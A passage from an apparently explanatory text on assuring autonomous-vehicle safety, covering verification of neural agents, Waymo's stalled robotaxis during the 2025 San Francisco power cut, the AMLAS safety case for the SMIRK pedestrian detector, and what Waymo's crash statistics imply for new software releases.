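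Akintunde and colleagues also showed that the question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Their method turns the network, its surroundings and the unsafe outcome into one set of linear constraints. For a ReLU unit with input x and output y, where x lies between l and u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

Here δ can be only 0 or 1. The constraints force y to equal x when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. A solver then searches for values that satisfy every constraint and lead to an unsafe state. If there are none, the agent is safe for that number of steps.

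The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. In an example from the journal version by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), an agent crossing a frozen lake may slip, so each move can take it in the chosen direction or to either side. With three outcomes per move, there are 59,049 possible paths after ten moves. If a platoon vehicle made one decision a second and each had three outcomes, a 90-second join would have 3^90 paths, a number with 43 digits. The researchers' parallel version checks paths separately and stops at the first violation, so it is better at finding early faults than at proving long manoeuvres safe.

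Their system also contains only one neural agent. With three, each vehicle's surroundings would include the other two networks. If each network had 300 units, as in ACAS Xu, a single 90-step path would need 81,000 switches. A more practical design might keep permissions in a hand-written agent like Kamali's and use networks only for perception or control. As with the Munich checker, retraining would then invalidate the evidence about perception but not the proofs.

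### Plans that nobody wrote in advance

A basic BDI agent chooses among existing plans and cannot invent new ones. Kamali and colleagues assumed a fixed plan library, although they note that developers could add a planning module. Suppose such a module generated a faster joining plan, in which the lorry changes lane before it asks to join. The AJPF proof would not cover this plan, because the plan was not in the code that AJPF checked.

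A runtime monitor could block any lane change that lacks permission, regardless of how the plan was produced. This works for safety properties, just as the Munich checker rejects unsafe trajectories. It cannot enforce liveness, because blocking actions does not make a vehicle join the platoon.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) propose broader checks during operation, which they call self-certification. The vehicle checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. They do not expect a vehicle that has left those limits to re-certify itself.

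The vehicle's agent would use a "safety model" of those limits, a "self model" of how its parts are working, and models of its tasks and its interactions with people. In one example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. When its antenna is damaged, the drone updates its self model. A monitor detects that the drone can no longer meet the requirement and alerts the agent. If only the receiving side has failed, the drone can keep transmitting. Otherwise it may find another way to communicate or make an emergency landing.

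Fisher and colleagues suggest verifying the planning process itself, so that every new plan it produces respects the vehicle's limits and abilities. That would be a much stronger result than checking a list of plans, but they do not demonstrate it. They propose an architecture but do not test it, and engineers would at first have to write the monitors by hand from safety documents.

Self-certification could help a platoon if the certified limits covered the platoon as a whole. A vehicle might stop platooning when messages take more than half a second to arrive, for example. But if each vehicle monitors only its own brakes, sensors and computers, the platoon can exceed its limits without any vehicle detecting a problem.

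### Counting the situations tested

Engineers have to test interactions in systems too complex to prove safe, and they need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, propose measuring the range of situations a robot has faced in simulation. Unlike code coverage, this measure depends on what happens around the vehicle.

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how this 2021 framework uses the measure to generate tests. Software records how often each situation has come up, then chooses the next batch to fill the gaps. For the platoon, testers might vary four things:

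- whether the newcomer joins at the front, middle or rear of the followers
- whether the lane change succeeds, is late or fails
- whether messages arrive on time, late or not at all
- whether another vehicle asks to join, asks to leave or does neither

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 situations. A third of them include a failed lane change, the case missing from Kamali's first model. Testers would have found that fault early, but only because someone had listed failure as a possible outcome of a lane change.

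Experiments so far give little reason to think that situation coverage finds more faults than random testing. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared the two on a simple simulated car with planted faults, and situation coverage had only a very slight advantage. Proma and Alexander, in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, found no advantage at a simulated junction. When the list of situations is short, random tests may reach most of them anyway. Situation coverage is still useful for showing which situations nobody has tested, which a count of simulated miles does not show.

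### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) described cars stopping mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

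According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. This created a backlog, so some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

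*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports figures that city officials later obtained from Waymo, including nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once, though some accounts treat the 1,600 stoppages as the number of cars. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

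The stopped Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair if a software failure means a car broke its own rules. But the cars were designed to stop and ask, and the safety of that rule depended on how quickly someone answered.

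### A queue that no single car can cause

The same rule can be safe for one car and hazardous for a fleet. Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long an answer takes, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants, each answer takes one minute, and on an ordinary day each car asks once every two hours. The assistants then receive about seven requests a minute and can answer 70.

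During a power cut, each car asks after every five minutes of driving. With immediate answers, a car would go through one cycle of driving and asking every six minutes, so 800 cars would make 133 requests a minute. The assistants can't keep up, and cars start to queue. The queue stops growing when so many cars are standing still that the rest make only 70 requests a minute. At that point:

- 350 cars are driving
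- 70 cars are getting an answer
- 380 cars are waiting, for an average of almost five and a half minutes each

Under these assumptions, the assistants can serve up to 420 cars with hardly any waiting. Testing one car at a dark signal, or even 100 at once, would therefore not reveal the problem. Each car would stop, get an answer and drive on, as its specification requires.

The hazard arises because the cars share both software and remote assistants. With the same software, one event makes them all request help at about the same time, whereas human drivers would hesitate at different moments and resolve their own doubts. With the same assistants, each request makes the others wait longer. Real traffic can make this worse because a waiting car blocks the vehicles behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote staff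 may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

A test environment in which remote help always arrives promptly has the same flaw as Kamali's first model, in which lane changes always succeeded. To find the hazard, engineers would have to include the support team in the model and check a property such as "every car at a junction gets an answer within two minutes". Uppaal can express such a property, but whether it holds would depend on the size of the fleet. Adding 100 cars could make it false without any change to the software. The number of cars needing help at once would also belong on the list for situation coverage.

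The cars can also all lose their remote connection at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. If cars can't reach a remote assistant, extra staff won't help, so each car needs a safe way to clear the junction by itself.

Waymo's main response was a fleet-wide update that tells cars about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the calculation above, if cars asked half as often, driving for ten minutes between requests, only 30 would be waiting. But people would then have fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a mistake in the update would affect every car that installed it. Human answers can also be wrong, as Waymo's school bus recall later showed. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described better hotline training and a system for prioritising problems,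 but SFCTA notes that the company would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. Outsiders need that figure to repeat even a rough calculation like this one.

A fix for dark traffic signals also doesn't cover other events that affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis itself, so Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

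## A written safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Waymo's cars could wait safely at a dark junction only if someone responded quickly. A safety case is the place to record such an assumption, beside the claim that depends on it. For learned components, engineers in the car, aerospace and healthcare industries have used a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the argument into six stages, each with a claim, a list of evidence and a template for connecting the two. The method is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze.

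*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows all six stages for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. The team published the code, the images and the whole argument, so outsiders can compare the claims with the evidence.

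### Six claims and what would defeat them

A defeater is a fact or argument that would make a claim fail even though the evidence for it is genuine. The table gives one possible defeater for each AMLAS stage.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a stated environment | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the vehicle and its ODD | The hazard analysis overlooked people lying in the road |
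| 2. Safety requirements | The detector's numerical limits capture what the vehicle needs | Expert review or simulation | A detector can meet every limit and still lose sight of one person for two seconds |
| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Statistics on the images, checks of the labels | The training images include no children |
| 4. Learning | Developers chose a suitable model and trained it properly | Development log, internal tests | Developers tuned the model on its own test images |
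| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on images its developers never used | Independent tests, sometimes proofs | The test images have the same gaps as the training images |
| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets its requirements inside the vehicle, and goes on doing so | Integration tests, monitoring | The car's computer stores the weights with fewer digits |

SMIRK's argument depends heavily on its narrow scope. The ODD is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian may appear, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

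The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian. They judged that a driver could usually brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed, but could do nothing about a sudden needless stop. A driverless car has no driver to brake for a missed pedestrian, so the same network would need stricter limits there. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to account for such human help in the first stage.

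### From a vehicle requirement to a detector requirement

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from a requirement on the whole car, that it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assume a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that the car must recognise the pedestrian from 50 metres away.

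Braking at that rate takes three seconds and covers 25 metres. The other 25 metres give the car another second and a half, which would be a sensible allowance for confirming the detection and applying the brakes, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not list it separately. A safety case should list it, because a later engineer who thinks braking alone needs 50 metres may use up the same margin twice.

They then set limits for the detector:

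- It may miss a pedestrian in no more than one of every five images.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It must do both throughout the ODD, and when other components fail in specified ways.

The one-in-five limit relies on the next component in the car, which ignores changes that last for a single image. The camera takes 30 images a second, so the car moves just over half a metre between images.

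A limit on the average miss rate would be much weaker. Suppose a detector misses the person in 7 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row is 0.07^5, or less than two in a million. But a detector with the same average could fail only on people in dark coats, missing the same 7 per cent of people in every image.

The SMIRK team adapted these requirements for their country road. A car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres in four seconds, so most of their limits apply to pedestrians up to 80 metres away. They took one limit, 93 per cent accuracy, from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues gave it as an example of a performance requirement. The SMIRK team checked that their system could work with this figure, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

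*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines a way to do that for a stop-sign detector. Developers would decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide that by the number of signs it will encounter over that distance. The result is an acceptable chance of missing one sign, which they would convert into a limit per image. That conversion requires evidence about how misses cluster. Paterson and colleagues still list precise metrics for safety requirements among the method's open questions.

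### Images and training

Borg and colleagues generated the data with scripts that walked eight simulated people past a stationary car at different speeds, angles and distances. This produced 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian. Another 100 scenes showed a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The simulator tracks every pedestrian's position, so the labels are accurate without human labelling.

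To support the claim of balance, the team compared the eight pedestrian figures with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 57 per cent of pedestrians killed in Sweden, adult women 31 per cent and people under 20 the other 12 per cent. The team used four men, three women and one boy, raising the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias.

They then divided the figures among three sets of images, so that nobody the network saw in training would appear in its tests:

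| Set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, boy, road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a demanding test of whether the network can recognise new people. However, the claim of balance applies to all the images together, and the training images show only two men, one woman and no children.

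The detector is YOLOv5s, a standard network with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around each suspected pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. The team set the minimum accepted score at 0.448 to keep the rate of false detections in the development images at 0.1 per cent. On the internal test images, the rate rose to 0.42 per cent, mostly because the network classified cones and spheres as people.

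A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If the network finds only the top third of a person, this counts as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers to the project often misunderstood this, and recommend training staff in what the measures mean.

To reduce the false detections, SMIRK has a second network, an anomaly detector, which compresses the part of the image inside the box and then rebuilds it. This network was trained on the development images, so it rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake.

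### What the independent tests found

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in training the detector, tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
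| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The testers concluded that SMIRK with its anomaly detector met every requirement, but the last row uses the wrong limit. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of five-image runs, while the last row applies a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's rate was 2.3 per cent, so it fails the requirement as written.

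The same figure shows that the misses cluster. Within 80 metres, the complete system missed about 2 per cent of pedestrian images. If those misses were independent, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the five-image runs would contain two or more misses, but the actual share is about six times as high.

The published results also reveal where the extra misses came from. The anomaly detector rejected every cube and pyramid, as the team intended, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Breaking down the misses at all distances by person gives a clearer picture:

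| Person | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the failures to detect the boy happened when he was more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The road worker accounts for 92 per cent of the misses that the anomaly detector added, and all of those were within 50 metres. This is probably because nobody in the development images wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector treated the road worker as something other than a person.

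SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in almost 4 per cent of his images, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the businesswoman. The log of known errors covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the road worker. One bad image could stop SMIRK from braking for him at all, because once it has rejected an object, it goes on rejecting it.

### Putting the detector in a car

In the last stage, the team ran the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, avoiding a collision in 23, and in none of the 13 with a shape. The road worker appeared in four scenarios, too few to reveal a fault that affects a few per cent of images.

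In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to about 3 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. Full braking during the second or so before impact should have cut the car's speed by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues note that the speed barely changed but don't explain why. The test still counted as a pass because it only required SMIRK to start braking.

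Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and several of their reasons concern the simulator. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody scripts it, so the scenes contained no deer, road signs or plastic bags. Apart from moving clouds, the background hardly changed. All pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes shared another, which may have made the radar's task unrealistically simple. Some of the team had previously found that similar scenarios can turn out very differently in two simulators. Borg and colleagues expect that the requirements would carry over to a real car, but that the data and deployment stages would change the most.

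Using a detector in a real car raises problems that did not arise with SMIRK. For example, Paterson and colleagues note that a car's computer may need a smaller version of the network, with less precise weights. The developers would then have to repeat the verification tests on that computer. In a thesis defended in December 2025, Feifel warns that a change in a car's surroundings can expose weaknesses in its pedestrian detector.

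### How AMLAS relates to the standards

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so developers have to combine it with broader standards. ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' document from December 2024, covers the AI in a road vehicle, from its safety requirements and training data to monitoring in use. ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), ISO/TS 5083 is meant particularly for cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback, and it treats AI as software that needs its own safety evidence. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product but lets developers choose their methods. None of these documents contains a figure for how many pedestrians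 a detector may miss.

### After retraining

Suppose SMIRK's developers add pictures of the road worker to the development images and retrain both networks. The old test results would then come from networks that are no longer in the car. Under current practice, the developers would have to repeat all six AMLAS stages. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes repeating only the parts that the change affects.

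The process begins before the first release, when developers find each assumption in the safety case that could stop being true and set up a monitor for it. When a monitor raises an alarm, or developers want to improve the model, they assess which parts of the argument the change affects. They may decide to restrict where the vehicle operates instead of retraining. If they do retrain, they plan the training and the new assurance work together to keep as much of the old argument as possible.

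Applied to the road worker, the idea gives roughly this division:

| Stage | What survives | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The ODD and the two hazards | Nothing, unless the update also extends the ODD |
| Safety requirements | The limits | Which limit applies to repeated misses, 1% or 3% |
| Data | The labels and relevance of the old images | The labels of the new images, the balance of the enlarged set, replacement test images |
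| Learning | The reasons for choosing this type of network | The training log, both cut-off scores, the internal tests |
| Verification | The test plan and the choice of testers | Every test result |
| Deployment | The evidence about the radar, the brakes and the computer | The integration tests and the monitors |

The need for replacement test images is easy to overlook. Once the networks have trained on images of the road worker, the team can no longer use those images to test how the networks handle an unfamiliar person in work clothes. The simulator has only one road worker, so the team would have to create another for testing.

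In transfer learning, developers keep some of a network's layers fixed and retrain the others. Inspired by this, Picardi and colleagues suggest that the fixed layers may not need new assurance. Developers can reasonably reuse evidence about how they trained those layers, but not earlier test results. A fixed layer produces the same numbers as before, but the retrained layers may combine them differently, so the network's answer can change for any image.

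SMIRK typically takes 22 milliseconds to process an image, so rerunning all 208,884 verification images would take only about 77 minutes. Transfer assurance could save far more than that by reusing work done by people, such as labelling, hazard analysis and expert review. It is still only a proposal, and Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring a retrained model.

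### Comparing the new detector with the old one

An update can pass the old requirements without being an improvement. SMIRK's detector alone missed 0.18 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the limit is 7 per cent, so a retrained version could miss almost forty times as many and still pass.

A better test runs both versions on the same images and compares their answers one by one. Suppose the old detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrian images and the new one misses 150:

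| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 9,750 | 50 |
| **Old version misses** | 100 | 100 |

The new version is better overall, but it fails on 50 images that the old one got right. The developers may reasonably accept these regressions if they are scattered among many kinds of people and scenes, but if all 50 images show children, the update has made the car more dangerous for children.

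The developers should count encounters as well as images. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so the 50 regressions might come from 50 people the new version misses in one image each, or from two people it misses for two and a half seconds each, at SMIRK's ten images a second. The table would look the same in both cases, but the second is much worse.

The safety case should state in advance how large a regression the developers will accept for any one group. If they choose the limit after seeing the results, they can pick one that the new version meets.

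### Keeping the argument current

Once a car is on the road, it can gather evidence about the assumptions in its safety case. A safety case that developers revise in response to such evidence is called a dynamic safety case. The main difficulty is that the car usually has only its own sensors, so it has no independent way to detect that it has missed a pedestrian.

Picardi and colleagues suggest several indirect signs. A pedestrian can't vanish from the middle of an open road, so if a detection suddenly disappears, the detector has probably failed. A 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a false detection, and the car can use its satellite position to check that it is on a motorway. A moisture sensor can warn that fog is thicker than it was in the tests. Frequent emergency stops can point to a fault before anyone is hurt.

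SMIRK could use its radar in a similar way. Developers could record each case where the radar detects an object on a collision course and the first network identifies a pedestrian, but the anomaly detector rejects that result. People reviewing a sample of those images would soon notice the road worker. They would not find pedestrians whom both the radar and the camera had missed, so a low count would not prove the detector safe.

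Paterson and colleagues distinguish checks that the vehicle makes while operating from slower reviews by people. For the first kind, they cite Denney and Pai, who demonstrated monitors and recovery measures for an uncrewed aircraft that uses neural networks to taxi. For the second, they describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, staff found that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to reconsider their original hazard analysis, which had missed this hazard. This is evidence that a safety case can need correcting even when the model has not changed.

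Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a broader attempt to build safety cases that can change with the system. It limits arguments to five types of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or making it more specific, and records defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) in the argument itself. Developers must answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it.

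Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving company Wayve, add a template for finding gaps. It divides the work into three parts: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. For each part, developers use a checklist borrowed from factory quality control, which covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. They enter the results in spreadsheets, and software can use these to draw the argument. This should make frequent updates easier.

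Chen and colleagues apply the template in a case study of an end-to-end driving system. This kind of case study can show that developers can use the template to organise an argument. To find out whether it also keeps the argument correct, researchers would need to follow its use through a series of software updates and check whether it exposed the updates that made the car worse. Field data can also provide statistical evidence about the safety of the whole car, as Waymo's driving record does.

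### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Developers usually write a safety case because they want to release a product. That gives them a reason to look for evidence that it is safe and to stop once they have enough. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. AMLAS is meant to prevent this by having developers build the argument alongside the component, but its templates still start from the claim that the component is safe.

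SMIRK shows how this can happen without dishonesty. The team wanted to demonstrate a complete safety case and had no product to sell. They formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and gave the verification to engineers who had not trained the model. Even so, they tested one requirement against a looser limit and didn't list the road worker among the known errors. Both problems are visible in their tables, but they had organised the argument around showing that SMIRK met its limits.

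Supporters of Assurance 2.0 would reply that developers should search for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false. For SMIRK, a reviewer might have written down "the anomaly detector rejects people in unfamiliar clothes". The team would then have had to compare results for each person, which would have exposed the problem. They could have retrained the anomaly detector, switched it off for objects that the radar identified as human, or accepted the risk openly.

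This helps only if someone thinks of the right defeater. The developers know the system best, but they also share the assumptions that went into it. Outside reviewers are more likely to question those assumptions, provided they can see the evidence. SMIRK's team published its evidence, but companies are rarely as free to do so. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team therefore removed most of the details about which partner had done what, and accepted that this weakened the study.

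A reviewer also needs the power to delay a release. Infotiv's engineers were independent of the people who trained the detector but belonged to the same research project. An approval authority is in a stronger position when the law requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, as the UN rules for driverless vehicles do. The authority still needs staff who can find the weak points in a long technical argument. Chen and colleagues favour Assurance 2.0 but acknowledge that handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice remains one of its limitations.

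## What Waymo's driving record proves about its next software release

A driving record can establish how often the whole car will hurt someone, which a safety case for a detector can't. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas. But the software changed repeatedly over those miles, and the next release will have driven few or none of them. The record is evidence about that release only if there is a reason to think the results from earlier versions still apply.

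### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash figures for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, it estimates how many such crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate number, Waymo and benchmark |
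|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 and 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 and 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 and 58 |

Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. In collisions with other vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 against an expected 169.

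Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash reports and state traffic estimates for the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the robotaxis use, leaving out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each area by how much Waymo drives there.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

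Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

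The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 per cent fewer than cars of all ages. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

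Researchers outside the company have found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. The institute may have counted different kinds of crash, so its figure of 68 per cent does not necessarily contradict Waymo's 82 per cent.

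Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objecting that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. This limits the comparison to such roads but doesn't undermine the result there.

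The comparison also leaves out some kinds of harm. To match police data, Waymo counts a crash only if it involved contact with the robotaxi. If a robotaxi stops without warning and two other drivers collide while avoiding it, their crash does not count. The 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut does not count either.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant. It has driven too few freeway miles to compare its record there. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries.

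### How far a car must drive

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile. Its chance of completing a mile without one is 1 − F. If each mile is independent of the others, its chance of completing n miles is (1 − F)^n. A tester who wants confidence C chooses a distance that a car this dangerous would complete with probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the distance:

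n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Kalra and Paddock used this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. Their figure for the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95 per cent confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover this distance. For rare failures, the formula at 95 per cent confidence is approximately three divided by the failure rate.

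The 95 per cent is how often the test would fail a car exactly as dangerous as the national average, so such a car would still pass one test in twenty. It is not the probability that the car is safe.

Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but the formula requires that distance to be free of deaths. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Bloomfield and colleagues quote the RAND study's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting a car on sale.

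Real miles are not fully independent either, because a storm or a map error can affect thousands of them at once. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming the miles are independent.

### What one release collects

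Waymo's city totals grew by 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or about 4 million miles a week. If the company installed new driving software every four weeks, which is only an assumption, each version would drive about 16 million miles before the next one replaced it.

If nobody died in those 16 million miles, the formula would give 16 per cent confidence that the version was no deadlier than the national average. Reaching 95 per cent would take as many miles as 17 releases collect. Other outcomes need less driving:

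| Outcome | Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no worse than the human one | Crashes expected in 16 million miles at Waymo's past rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.8 million | 11 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 8.7 million | 0.4 |
| Serious injury or death | 14.3 million | 0.2 |
| Death | 275 million | Waymo gives no separate figure |

A software version would meet the human standard for serious crashes if it drove 14.3 million miles without one, which would take almost all of the four weeks before its replacement arrived. But Waymo's past rate is almost 20 times better than that standard, so a release could be much worse than its predecessors and still meet it. To show that a release is no worse than the past rate of three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, Waymo would have to drive it about 271 million miles without one. A version ten times as dangerous as its predecessors would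 have a 17 per cent chance of going four weeks without a serious crash.

Injury crashes are common enough to give an earlier warning. Waymo could investigate any release that has 17 or more injury crashes in 16 million miles. This rule would flag about 5 per cent of releases whose injury rate had not changed and 86 per cent of those whose rate had doubled. However, a faulty release would already have driven those 16 million miles before it was caught. The crash total also might not reveal that a release had lost a single uncommon behaviour, as in the case that led to Waymo's school bus recall.

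Waymo says it combines miles from different software releases because smaller groups of miles give less statistical power. Researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine data from several manufacturers for the same reason. Combining releases is a sound way to find out whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question and assesses it by other means before release.

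### Letting old miles count for new software

Most updates leave much of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding the miles driven on earlier software after every update would waste evidence. Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have used a method called conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much those miles should count.

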